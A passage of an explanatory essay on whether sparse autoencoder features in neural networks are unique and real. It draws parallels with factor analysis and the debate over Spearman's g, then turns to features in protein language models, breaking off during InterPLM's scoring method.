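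The first pair of factors looks like a skill with words and a skill with numbers. The second looks like a general ability that raises every score, plus a leaning towards numbers over words. The psychologists Louis Thurstone and Charles Spearman favoured accounts of roughly these two kinds. Testing more pupils wouldn't show which pair is right, because both models give the same test scores for every pupil. PCA can't distinguish them either, because the variance is again the same at every angle.

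### An impossibility theorem

Locatello and colleagues proved a more general result in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2019). Many researchers had hoped that a network trained without labels would separate the factors behind its images, for example by giving one number for an object's colour and another for its shape.

The theorem assumes at least two continuous, statistically independent factors. Such factors can be transformed in infinitely many ways into new ones that have the same overall distribution, even though each new factor depends on all the old ones. If the factors follow bell curves, a rotation is enough. If they don't, one can stretch each factor until it follows a bell curve, rotate, and then undo the stretching.

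If one network turns the old factors into images, another can take the new factors, convert them back to the old ones and produce the same images just as often. Without further assumptions about the data or the model, unlabelled images therefore can't show which factors are right. Labels can determine the factors, and so can further assumptions, such as sparsity.

Finding the right factors wouldn't guarantee that anyone understood them. Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023) argue in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* that a representation can keep its factors perfectly separate and yet communicate nothing to a particular person. For example, an explanation that mentions "intraepithelial" may give a doctor the information they need but mean nothing to the patient.

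### How sparsity can fix the dictionary

If every pupil had only one of the two skills, the original model would need one nonzero factor per pupil, while the rotated model would need two. A rule that favours few nonzero factors would therefore select the original, up to the order and signs of the factors.

An SAE relies on the same effect, but it usually has more directions than the layer has neurons, so sparsity alone is not enough. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello work out what else is needed in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). They call an SAE nearly identifiable if two independent training runs on unlimited data give almost the same directions and strengths, after reordering the features and flipping signs.

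Their first condition is a version of the restricted isometry property, which says that for any sparse list of strengths *z*,

(1 − δ)‖*z*‖² ≤ ‖*z*₁*v*₁ + … + *z*ₘ*v*ₘ‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖*z*‖²

where δ is small. In other words, a few directions added together never come close to cancelling out. To see why this helps, suppose two different lists of strengths, each with *k* active features, rebuild the same activation. Their difference has at most 2*k* nonzero entries and rebuilds to zero. If the inequality holds for 2*k* entries with δ below 1, only a list of zeros can do that, so the two lists were the same after all.

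Nobody can check this for every combination, because there are more than 10⁹⁶ ways to choose 40 active directions from 4,096. Nelson and colleagues therefore require it only for combinations that arise from the data, and their guarantee doesn't extend to other kinds of input.

They also need varied data. No two features must always occur together, each feature must sometimes be the only one that two inputs share, and the features' strengths must vary enough. Both SAEs must also reconstruct the activations almost perfectly. The differences between the two dictionaries shrink to zero as the reconstruction error does, but real SAEs often have large errors, as did the one that Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-4.

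Two runs can also agree on the dictionary and disagree about which features are active. Nelson and colleagues prove this with a dictionary much like one containing the directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.89). The activation (1, 1) is the sum of the first two directions, each at strength 1, or of the last two, each at a strength of about 0.75. Both sums use two features and leave no error.

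*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) gives a stronger uniqueness result. It assumes that a model's activations are sums of *M* well-separated feature directions with at most *K* active at once, and that every combination of *K* features occurs with sufficiently varied strengths. Under these assumptions, no other dictionary of the same size can rebuild the activations exactly with *K* or fewer active features. A smaller dictionary has to use at least 2*K* features on some inputs.

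Peng and colleagues call the *M* directions atomic features. The theorem doesn't show that any network has them, and they acknowledge that someone could take such a strong conclusion as evidence against the starting assumption. The theorem also doesn't rule out a larger dictionary that uses *K* or more features.

### How sparsity can choose the wrong dictionary

Peng and colleagues explain the tendency towards atomic features with the example of someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day. She could save a word by inventing "sidewalktree". But if she then saw a tree by itself, she would have to call it a "nosidewalk sidewalktree". Her vocabulary would then have two words, as it would with "tree" and "sidewalk", but she would need both of them to describe a tree on its own.

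The argument depends on trees and sidewalks sometimes occurring separately. If two concepts always occurred together, a single merged feature would represent both, and no data could distinguish them. If only one of them occurs alone, the result is absorption, as with the tennis feature that doesn't activate when there is a racket in the picture.

Let tennis have direction *v*₁ and strength *z*₁, and let rackets have *v*₂ and *z*₂. Any activation containing both can be rewritten as

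*z*₁*v*₁ + *z*₂*v*₂ = (*z*₁ − *z*₂)*v*₁ + *z*₂(*v*₁ + *v*₂)

The right-hand side uses a merged direction for "tennis with a racket". If the two strengths are equal, the first term disappears, so the merged version uses one active feature instead of two. Both versions rebuild the activation exactly. Suppose every tennis picture has a tennis strength of 1, one in ten also has a racket at strength 1, and the two directions are perpendicular and of length 1. The average L1 penalty is then 1.1λ for the true pair but about 1.04λ with the merged direction, because a merged feature of length 1 has a strength of only 1.41, while the true pair's strengths total 2. Training therefore favours the wrong dictionary. When the racket is weaker than the tennis, the tennis feature weakens without switching off, which is the softer absorption that Grandien and colleagues observed.

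Chanin and colleagues described absorption in *A is for Absorption* (2024) and studied this rewriting as a possible cause. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) gives an example of what Chanin and colleagues found: a general feature for words starting with L can stay inactive on "lion" if the dictionary also has a specific feature for "lion".

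Peng and colleagues measured something similar in SAEs trained on gemini-embedding-2, a Google model that turns texts into embeddings. For each of three dictionary sizes, they found the feature that best matched an initial "a". The table gives the percentage of cases in which each feature was active, for four two-letter beginnings.

| Features in the dictionary | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
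| 512 | 100 | 96 | 88 | 99 |
| 2,048 | 100 | 24 | 34 | 39 |
| 131,072 | 100 | 95 | 93 | 98 |

In the middle dictionary, separate features for "ab", "ap" and "as" had each absorbed part of the direction for "a". In the largest dictionary, the general feature reappeared. Peng and colleagues had predicted this because, under their theorem for general and specific concepts, the specific concept can sometimes be stronger than the general one. This would make the term *z*₁ − *z*₂ negative, which their SAEs don't allow.

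### Agreement between training runs

Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. An algorithm then paired each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other, making the pairs as similar as possible overall. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Each feature has one direction for reading the activation and another for rebuilding it. A feature counted as shared if matching by either direction gave the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7.

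That cosine corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees, so the turned factors in the school example would just pass. The standard is stricter than it sounds, because two random directions in a space of hundreds of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular.

Two SAEs with 32,768 features each, trained on the small language model Pythia-160M, shared only 42% of their features. SAEs with about 131,000 features, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of a typical SAE's features appeared in no other run. Some of these features had good descriptions. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model using that description was right 86.5% of the time about whether the feature was active.

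Agreement fell when the dictionary was larger or more features could be active, and rose with longer training. Paulo and Belrose doubt that absorption is the main cause, because absorption gets worse with longer training and fewer active features, both of which improve agreement. SAEs with ReLU and an L1 penalty agreed better than TopK ones. They conclude that an SAE usefully divides up the activations but doesn't give a universal list of the features the model uses.

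A larger study of a smaller model was more encouraging. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 features on GPT-2. They called a feature stable if at least 95% of the other runs contained a similar one, and unstable if at most 5% did. About 52% of the features were stable and 10% unstable. Longer training lowered the unstable share, but it levelled off at about 8%.

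Removing stable features also damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable features, and tended to respond to spelling and punctuation. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the automated descriptions of unstable features and 11% of those of stable features.

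To test whether unstable features could still reflect something real, Gerasimov and colleagues made artificial activations from 100 known directions in a 32-dimensional space. Eighty were spread throughout the space, and the other 20 lay in a single plane. Newly trained SAEs recovered the 80 almost every time. A feature for one of the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the runs found largely the same plane. This is the rotation problem again, because any direction in a plane is a combination of two others. Directions crowded into one plane therefore break the restricted isometry condition, and different runs can learn different ones.

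The unstable features of GPT-2 behave somewhat similarly. The main directions spanned by one run's unstable features also accounted well for those of other runs. But these features spread over roughly 60% of the layer's dimensions, compared with 80% for the stable ones, and agreement on so large a region is much weaker evidence than agreement on a plane. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that every unstable feature arises this way.

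### Attempts to make dictionaries agree

*Archetypal SAE* (Fel et al., 2025) proposes one remedy, which is to make each direction a weighted average of real activations so that training can't place a direction where there are no data. This made dictionaries for image models more stable. Studies of such remedies have used different dictionary sizes, levels of sparsity and training procedures, so their gains are hard to compare.

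Nelson and colleagues made three successive changes to a TopK SAE. First, they allowed negative strengths, because ordinary SAEs often learn two opposite directions where one would do. They then added a penalty on active directions that come close to violating the isometry condition, and finally an encoder that corrects its strengths over five steps. The table shows the average similarity of matched directions between runs, and the overlap between the sets of features active on the same input, where 1 means complete agreement.

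| Version | Directions, artificial data | Active features, artificial data | Directions, Pythia-160M | Active features, Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| With negative strengths | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| With the penalty as well | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| With the five-step encoder as well | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

On artificial data, the full version is almost perfectly identifiable. On Pythia, it reconstructs the activations best, but its results from separate training runs match slightly less closely than those of the plain TopK SAE. The version with only the first change is the most stable. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training runs get stuck at different solutions. The artificial data was also generated from a sparse dictionary, and nobody knows whether Pythia's activations have that structure.

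In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) drop the encoder. Their method, ConSDL, searches for the best sparse strengths for each input separately, and only then adjusts the directions. They tested it on two image models and two language models. The average similarity of directions between runs was 0.84, and the average correlation between the strengths of matched features was 0.78. These scores are 17.6% and 35.9% higher than the average of six kinds of SAE, but only 1.9% and 13.3% higher than the best SAE on each measure. ConSDL also takes more computing time, and they tried it only on fairly small models.

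One can also train several SAEs and keep the features they share. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features from many runs, removed near-duplicates and built a new dictionary from those that recurred most often. After brief further training, the dictionary reconstructed the activations about as well as an ordinary SAE.

Peng and colleagues are more optimistic about ordinary SAEs, provided they are large enough and allow a suitable number of active features. According to their recovery principle, a dictionary of size *m* contains feature *i* if

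*p*ᵢ ≥ *C* · *T*(*m*)

where *p*ᵢ is how often the feature is active, *T*(*m*) adds up the frequencies of all features beyond the *m* most common, and *C* is a constant. Enlarging the dictionary lowers *T*(*m*), so common features should stay while rarer ones join them. The guarantee is weak. If the frequencies fall off as 1/*i*², a dictionary four times as large is certain to contain only twice as many of the true features, although simulated SAEs recovered far more than the theorem promises.

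Peng and colleagues tested whether different dictionaries contain the same features, using two embedding models and dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. About 70% of the features in a dictionary of 4,096 had a match in all five larger dictionaries. Between SAEs trained on different collections of text, 26% to 59% of features matched, compared with at most 15% for PCA. Paulo and Belrose found less agreement in larger dictionaries, but both results could be true if the common features persist and the additional rare ones vary from run to run. Peng and colleagues varied dictionary size and training data, so their tests don't settle how much random starting weights matter for embeddings.

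### What the manager can conclude

Suppose the manager trains ten SAEs and finds a feature for mottling in three of them. The other seven may have divided the same patterns differently, with one feature for blemishes in general and another for mottling as opposed to bruising. This is similar to the division into general ability and a leaning towards numbers. She can check whether a few features from one of the other seven combine to rebuild the mottling direction. A continuous pattern, such as the days of the week, can be divided in even more ways.

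The mottling may also be missing from the seven SAEs because it is rare. If she kept only the features that appeared every time, she would lose many of the rarest ones, and a pattern that growers have overlooked could easily be among them. Her three features may still be noise, but their instability doesn't prove it.

If all ten SAEs contain the feature, she can be fairly sure it isn't an accident of one run. Gerasimov and colleagues found that nearly all the stable features disappeared when they trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, so stability depends on something the network has learned. But runs can also agree because they share a method. Balagansky and colleagues (2024) had some success matching features between neighbouring layers of Google's Gemma 2 models, but Paulo and Belrose later learned that Google had started all of those SAEs from the same random seed, and they think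 the success probably depended on that shared seed.

Duplicate features can raise a stability score too. When Choi and colleagues removed the part of ConSDL that discourages similar directions, the directions learned for one image model agreed better between runs (0.85 instead of 0.78), but 5,564 of the 12,288 features were near-copies of others.

Absorption is the hardest of these to detect by retraining, because the same penalty favors the same merged feature in every run. All ten SAEs could contain a mottling feature that doesn't activate on bruised apples, and she might mistake the gap for part of the concept. She would do better to change the method as well as the seed. When Peng and colleagues let their smaller dictionaries use as many active features as the largest one, the gap in the feature for "a" disappeared.

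## When a statistical factor is taken for a real thing

A feature can appear in every dictionary and still not match anything the network uses as a unit. Suppose the mottled apples nearly all come from one orchard, whose fruit is also small and dusty. Different SAEs may then agree on a single feature that summarizes all three properties. If the manager concludes that the network has one detector behind this feature, and that the detector causes its predictions of rot, she has reified the feature, which means she has treated a statistical summary as a real thing that causes the measurements. Psychologists have argued about reification for more than a century, mostly in debates about intelligence.

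### Spearman's general factor

The British psychologist Charles Spearman (1904), in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, compared pupils' marks in subjects such as classics with tests of how finely they could distinguish sounds, sights and weights. As Tucker-Drob (2009) recounts, Spearman found that people who did well on one measure tended to do well on the others, even when the tasks had little in common. He inferred that people differ in a general ability, *g*, which they can apply to any task, and that each task also requires a specific ability of its own:

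score = loading × *g* + specific part

If the specific parts are uncorrelated, two tests can correlate only through *g*, and their correlation is the product of their loadings. The table shows four tests with loadings of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, from an example in Godfrey Thomson's *The Factorial Analysis of Human Ability* (1951).

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | – | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
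| Test 2 | 0.42 | – | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Test 3 | 0.48 | 0.56 | – | 0.72 |
| Test 4 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.72 | – |

Spearman was the first to notice that real tables of correlations tend to have this kind of order. The columns are proportional. In the rows for tests 1 and 2, for example, the number under test 4 is always 1.125 times the number under test 3. It follows that

*r*₁₂*r*₃₄ = *r*₁₃*r*₂₄ = *r*₁₄*r*₂₃ = 0.3024

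where *r*₁₂ is the correlation between tests 1 and 2. Spearman calculated the differences between such products, known as tetrad differences, for a whole table. If they were all close to zero, he took this as evidence of one common factor.

Real tests fit the pattern only roughly. Roskam (1992) concludes that *g* in this strict sense does not exist, but adds that Spearman knew two tests could deviate from the pattern if they shared something besides *g*. Spearman also admitted that he had identified *g* "only by pointing out where it can be found" and could not describe it. He still thought it was more than a statistic, and according to Science News' *Essence of g*, he connected it with "mental energy".

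### Thurstone's abilities and Gould's charge

Louis Thurstone drew several abilities from the same kind of data. *Factorial Studies of Intelligence* (Thurstone, 1941) describes a verbal factor, V, as one of the clearest. It contributes to scores on tests of vocabulary, reading comprehension and proverbs, and on arithmetic problems written out in sentences. Thurstone warned against guessing which factors a test involves from its content alone. As with the school tests in the earlier example, a rotation can turn one account into the other without changing how well it fits the data.

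In *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that *g* could have no inherent reality because it depended on the choice of axes. An analyst who runs one axis through the middle of the tests finds *g*, while one who rotates the axes towards groups of tests finds Thurstone's abilities and little or no *g*. Gould accused the field of treating *g* as a real thing and then ranking people by how much of it they had.

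Many specialists thought Gould's book was unfair. Arthur Jensen, a prominent defender of *g*, wrote in *The Debunking of Scientific Fossils and Straw Persons* (1982) that the book was itself an example of the problem it described, ideology distorting science. Davis (1983), another hostile critic, reported that the popular press had praised it almost without exception, while nearly all the reviews in scientific journals were highly critical. One of those reviewers disputed Gould's claim that the US Army's intelligence tests had led to a law restricting immigration. In a retrospective review (1995), John Carroll objected to the book's account of factor analysis.

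Unlike the complaints about history and motives, one technical reply does affect the argument about rotation. Thurstone's abilities correlate positively with one another, and an analyst who allows for this can extract a general factor from the abilities themselves. *g* then sits at the top of a hierarchy instead of disappearing. *Introduction to the Special Section on Cognitive Abilities* (2004) reports wide agreement on such a hierarchy.

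Defenders also point to how much *g* explains and predicts. The psychologist Ian Deary estimates that it explains 40 to 50 per cent of the variance in a varied set of mental tests, and researchers have used scores for general and specific abilities to forecast people's later lives. The forecasts are good evidence that *g* is more than an artefact of the calculations, because a meaningless number would not predict anything. But they don't settle whether *g* is one thing, because a summary of many causes can predict as well as a single cause can.

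### Thomson's counterexample

Thomson had raised a more basic problem in 1916. A table of correlations can have exactly the order Spearman was looking for even if no general factor produced it.

In *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, Thomson (1916) used dice to avoid arguments about psychology. Each throw of 145 dice represented one boy, and his score on each of ten tests was the total of certain dice. Of the 145 dice, 109 counted towards only one test each, and the other 36 counted towards several tests but never more than five, so no die affected all ten. Two tests correlate to the extent that they share dice. For example, one test used 20 dice and another used 21, with five in common, which gives a correlation of 5/√(20 × 21), or 0.244.

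Thomson and his students threw dice for 36 imaginary boys, 5,220 dice in all, and treated the totals as real test scores. Spearman had two criteria for how nearly proportional the columns of a correlation table were, with a correction for sampling error. A value of 1 on either criterion indicated a general factor, and the dice data gave 1.04 and 1.01. Thomson estimated that an experimenter would need more than a thousand boys to begin distinguishing the dice arrangement, which had no general factor, from one that did.

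Thomson had arranged the dice carefully, and Spearman objected to the comparison with prearranged materials. Thomson replied that if dice arranged this way could pass the test, passing it could not show how the scores had arisen. His later sampling theory didn't need a special arrangement.

Suppose the mind contains *N* small, independent causes of equal variability, and each test draws on a random share of them. One test uses a share *p* and another uses a share *q*, so on average they have *pqN* causes in common. The scores have standard deviations proportional to √(*pN*) and √(*qN*). The average correlation is therefore

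*r* = *pqN* / √(*pN* × *qN*) = √(*pq*)

If there are 10,000 causes and two tests use shares of 0.36 and 0.49 of them, the tests use 3,600 and 4,900 causes and have about 1,764 in common. Their correlation is 1,764/4,200, or 0.42.

If four tests use shares of 0.36, 0.49, 0.64 and 0.81, the formula gives every number in the table above, including the three equal products of 0.3024. Spearman's method would return a general factor with loadings of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, which are just the square roots of the shares.

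The correlations don't require a general factor made up of the roughly 9% of causes that would affect all four tests. If there were ten tests that each used half the causes, only about ten causes in 10,000 would affect them all, and the average correlation would still be 0.5.

In 1916 Thomson warned readers not to conclude that general ability is a fiction, because the mathematics left the question open. He later became more confident of his own theory. Tredoux (2025), in *A gaggle of g's*, quotes him as calling the causes behind the factors "an inextricable tangle". Tredoux thinks the theory still assumes *g*, but splits it into pieces. If every cause can help with any test, then all the causes together are already a general ability, and the share of them that a test uses is its loading. Chance alone doesn't produce the pattern, because the tests would have no causes to share unless some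 causes were useful for many tests. Tredoux asks why treating many small causes as real should be better than treating one large cause as real.

The arithmetic supports part of this reply. The sum of all 10,000 causes for each person correlates with the first test at 3,600/√(3,600 × 10,000), or 0.6. That is the test's loading on *g*, and the same holds for the other tests, so the sum behaves just as *g* would in every correlation. But it isn't a further cause. If training strengthened a few of the small causes, scores would rise only on the tests that use them, whereas strengthening a single general ability would raise scores on all the tests, in proportion to their loadings.

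Correlations can't distinguish the two accounts, so *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010) tentatively suggests looking at the expected scores instead. A model with fewer factors than tests confines these scores to a flat region with as many dimensions as there are factors. Thomson's model, with more causes than tests, seems to impose no such limit.

### Abilities that strengthen one another

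Skills can also correlate without sharing any causes at the start. In *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006), van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues propose that mental abilities help one another develop, a process called mutualism. For instance, a child with a larger vocabulary finds reading easier, and reading teaches the child more words.

A simplified version with two skills shows how this works. Let *K*₁ be the vocabulary a child would reach without help from reading, and *K*₂ the reading ability the child would reach without help from vocabulary. These vary equally between children and are uncorrelated. Each skill then gains a fifth of the other:

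*x*₁ = *K*₁ + 0.2*x*₂

*x*₂ = *K*₂ + 0.2*x*₁

Solving the equations gives *x*₁ = (*K*₁ + 0.2*K*₂)/0.96 and *x*₂ = (*K*₂ + 0.2*K*₁)/0.96. Each skill now depends on both starting values, and the correlation between the two skills is 0.4/1.04, or about 0.38. When many skills help one another, they all correlate positively, and factor analysis finds a general factor even though nothing in the model corresponds to *g*.

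If this is how the correlations arise, the general factor should get stronger as children develop. *Dynamic mutualism versus g factor theory* (2013) looked for such a change in the test scores of 5,200 people aged 2.5 to 90. The factor strengthened slightly up to about the age of 10, but differences in how many subtests each age group took may explain much or all of the increase. The study therefore did not confirm mutualism, though it acknowledges important limitations. *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence* (Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn, 2009) defends Thomson's basic point that the data never required Spearman's interpretation.

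### Summary variables and hypothesised entities

Part of the dispute is about what sort of claim it is to say that people have *g*. MacCorquodale and Meehl (1948) distinguish intervening variables, which only summarise observations, from hypothetical constructs, which are supposed to be unobserved things or processes.

The packing house could define an orchard's "bruisability" as the average number of bruises on its apples after a standard fall. The word means nothing beyond that average, so explaining the bruises as an effect of bruisability reifies the average. By contrast, if the manager suspects that a fungus is causing the mottling, she could be wrong even if the mottling and the rot were related exactly as she predicted, because something else might be causing both.

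Disagreement about such "useful fictions" is much older than intelligence tests. *Deconstructing, reconstructing, preserving Paul E Meehl's legacy of construct validity* discusses the influence of Jeremy Bentham and Hans Vaihinger. Thomson wrote in 1950 that his quarrel with other psychologists would end if they admitted that factors might be no more real than an average or a cost-of-living index. He conceded that *g* could still have a real influence on people's lives but, according to Tredoux, dropped this concession from the next edition of his book.

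Calling *g* a summary is enough for people who only want a summary, but a researcher who thinks a test measures something beyond its own score needs evidence. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) discusses what that evidence should be when no single criterion adequately defines the property. One of its examples is the MMPI, a personality questionnaire whose developers first showed that it could separate groups of patients from other people. That was enough for sorting people, but later researchers also wanted to know what personality went with each pattern of scores.

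Cronbach and Meehl proposed testing a whole set of predicted relationships, which they called a nomological network. A measure of anxiety, for example, might have to rise before an examination, fall after successful treatment and agree with reports from people who know the patient. *ALIGNS* (2025) explains that they thought these relationships also give the word "anxiety" its meaning. In 1959, Campbell and Fiske distinguished convergent evidence, which shows that different measures of the same property agree, from discriminant evidence, which shows that a measure isn't just picking up a related property.

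This approach tests a theory much more severely than a table of correlations does, but two theories may still predict the same relationships. *The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) defines a test as valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. This standard is simpler, but it is harder to show that a test meets it. If mutualism fully explains the correlations, no test is a valid measure of *g* as a single ability, even if its scores predict success at school well.

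In *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, the same three psychologists argue that such a cause may explain why one pupil scores higher than another without describing anything that happens in either pupil's mind during the test. To show that it does, researchers would have to model each person's mental processes. In *What is causal about individual differences?*, Borsboom (2015) replies to the philosopher Naftali Weinberger's objection that a latent cause must also act within individuals.

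Psychologists haven't settled these questions. Revelle still complains in *The seductive beauty of latent variable models* (2024) that his colleagues treat hierarchies of factors as real things without checking whether other models would be more useful.

### From factors to features

In an SAE, the inputs correspond to pupils, the neurons to tests, and the features to factors. The comparison isn't exact, because Spearman explained many test scores with very few factors, while an SAE's dictionary is large and sparse. So Thomson's formula doesn't predict what an SAE will learn. But his objection still applies, because an SAE also learns from what occurs together, and patterns can occur together for many reasons.

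*Feature Hedging* (2025) gives an example with two known features. The first is active on a quarter of the inputs, and the second is active on a fifth of those inputs and no others. An SAE with room for only one feature should ideally learn the first, but it learned a mixture of the two.

Suppose the two directions are perpendicular, each has a strength of 1, and the learned feature adds the same amount whenever it is active. If the feature represents only the first pattern, the average squared error on inputs containing that pattern is 0.2, because a fifth of them also contain the second pattern, which the feature leaves out. If the feature also adds the second direction at a strength of 0.2, the error falls to 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64, or 0.16. Training therefore favours the mixture. A larger L1 penalty doesn't correct this, because the mixture is active no more often than a feature for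 the first pattern alone.

The merging depends on which patterns occur together in the data. In a toy test from *A is for Absorption*, an SAE with four features recovered four patterns perfectly when they were independent, but showed absorption when one pattern occurred only alongside another.

Much the same could happen to the manager. Her network may detect mottling, small size and dust separately, and use only the mottling to predict rot. If the three nearly always occur together in her photographs, one SAE feature may cover them all. It would be active on a consistent group of apples, have an accurate description ("fruit from the lower orchard") and predict rot on new photographs from the same orchards. None of this would show that the network has one detector for all three. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) gives a similar example of an SAE trained on data in which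 profession and gender are strongly correlated. A feature that links the two may have a different meaning, or none, when the data change.

Some interpretability researchers now use the psychologists' methods to look for such mistakes. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) considers a score meant to detect whether a restaurant review praises the service. Let *T* be 1 if the review praises the service and 0 if it doesn't, and let *N* be the same for the food. Compare two scores:

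*s*₁ = *T*

*s*₂ = *T* + α*N*

with α between 0 and 1. If α is 0.5, the second score is 0 or 0.5 for reviews that don't praise the service and 1 or 1.5 for reviews that do. A cut-off at 0.75 separates them perfectly, so the two scores are equally accurate even though the second also measures praise for food. To notice this, a researcher has to compare reviews that agree about the service and differ about the food. This is Campbell and Fiske's discriminant evidence, with the target held fixed.

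The check is harder when nobody has named the target, because the researcher doesn't know what to hold fixed. *The Proxy Presumption* (2026), on social measures built from embeddings, recommends reporting several kinds of evidence together. Stability is only a prerequisite, and researchers should also show that the measure adds something beyond the likely distractions and, where possible, agrees with an independent measure. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) likewise warns that finding the same feature in several dictionaries doesn't validate its meaning. Barez and colleagues advise researchers to present SAE features as "one valid approximate decomposition rather than the true features".

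Language model evaluation offers an even closer parallel to *g*. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) applies factor analysis to benchmark scores, treating the tasks as test items and the models as the people who take them, an analogy it calls "mathematical (rather than cognitive)". *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) looks for convergent and discriminant evidence in 56 benchmarks, and acknowledges that one dominant dimension of general ability may drive scores on many of them. Thomson's model offers another explanation, which is that the benchmarks may draw on overlapping sets of small skills. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) argues for applying the formal models of measurement theory to benchmarks, and *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) argues for Cronbach and Meehl's approach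 in particular.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Nobody can raise a pupil's *g* by one unit and leave everything else about the pupil unchanged, so psychologists have to rely on less direct evidence. Lee and Morris (2025) discuss studies that relate differences in DNA to test scores. Some of the associations also appear within families, which is one reason to think that they partly reflect the genes' effects and not just differences between families. Such studies can help explain why different tests correlate. But a gene acts on a whole person over many years, so studying its effects is a poor substitute for changing *g* itself.

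Researchers can alter one direction inside a network, rerun the same input, and attribute any difference in the output to that change. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) finds that people use "feature" for neurons, directions, dictionary entries and parts of circuits, all of which are internal units that a researcher can intervene on. Researchers can therefore look for a cause, as Borsboom and colleagues demand, much more easily in a network than in a person. They can also study what happens on one input instead of inferring it from differences between many.

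Researchers can also calculate a feature's strength exactly. Psychologists cannot do this for *g*, because the tests don't fully determine it. In the example with loadings of 0.6 to 0.9, the best estimate from the four tests accounts for only about 88% of the variance in *g*. Two versions of *g* could both fit the model perfectly and yet have a correlation as low as 0.77 with each other. *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation* (2026) extends this problem to data representation, citing work from the 1930s on whether *g* could be "real and unique". A trained SAE has a fixed formula for each strength, so two people who use it get the same number, but this doesn't establish whether the network uses a quantity with that value.

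Neither a good fit to the activations nor a high probe score shows that the network uses a feature. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) points out that an SAE direction may closely match a known direction even if its feature never activates, because separate weights determine when the feature is active.

Even a successful intervention may not rule out reification. If the manager reduces the feature that covers mottling, size and dust, the network may predict less rot, but it would also do so if it relied on mottling alone. She would have to test the three properties separately. She could wash the dusty apples and photograph them again, then compare large and small apples with the same amount of mottling. If the predictions changed only with the mottling, the network would not be using the feature as a unit, even if the feature described the orchard's apples well.

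## Features in protein models that match no annotation

It is easier to tell whether a feature is new to people if there is a list of what they already know. Biologists have something close to such a list for proteins. Several groups have fitted sparse autoencoders to language models trained on protein sequences. Most of the resulting features match nothing on the list, but that doesn't mean biologists lack the concepts.

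### Protein language models and Swiss-Prot

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Biologists write the chain as a string of letters, one for each amino acid, and call each position in the chain a residue. Part of the string for insulin, for example, is MALWMRLLPLLA.

A protein language model learns from such strings alone, without labels for what any protein does. To train ESM-2, a widely used model, its developers hid about 15% of the residues and had the model predict them from the rest. Residues that matter to a protein's shape or function tend to stay the same as species evolve, or to change together, and these regularities help the model predict the hidden residues. At each layer the model computes one activation per residue, so an SAE feature has a strength at every position along the chain, and researchers can see which parts of a protein activate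 it.

Swiss-Prot is the reviewed part of UniProt, a public protein database. An entry may record which residues take part in a chemical reaction, where the protein binds a metal ion, or where a domain (a distinct structural or functional unit) begins and ends. Each kind of annotation gives researchers a named group of residues to compare with a feature.

Annotation databases are incomplete. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* explains that experimenters have to locate regions that share a function and then align them to identify a motif, a short sequence pattern with that function. This work is slow, and by 2025 the Eukaryotic Linear Motif database contained only about 350 motifs.

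### How InterPLM scores a match

In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) ran 5 million protein sequences through the smallest version of ESM-2, which has six layers of 320 neurons. They trained SAEs with 10,240 features on each layer. For each layer, they tried 20 combinations of settings and kept the SAE whose features best matched Swiss-Prot annotations. This was a reasonable way to choose, but it favours familiar concepts, because it could have ruled out an SAE with more unfamiliar features.

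They then compared the features with 433 Swiss-Prot concepts on 50,000 proteins, divided into two halves. They scaled each feature's strength to between 0 and 1, counted the feature as active above a threshold, and kept the best of five thresholds for each concept. Their score combines two fractions:

precision = active residues inside the concept / all active residues

recall = domains with at least one active residue / all domains with the concept

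F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A feature matches a concept if its F1 is above 0.5 in both halves.

The unusual part is that recall counts domains, while precision counts residues. Simon and Zou explain why with a feature for tyrosine recombinases, a family of enzymes that cut and rejoin DNA. The feature is active on two positions in each of the 45 tyrosine recombinases in the test set, and never outside them, so its precision is 1. If recall also counted residues, it would be only 0.011, because the domains are long. The 90 active residues would be 1.1% of about 8,200, or two out of roughly 180 in each domain. F1 would be

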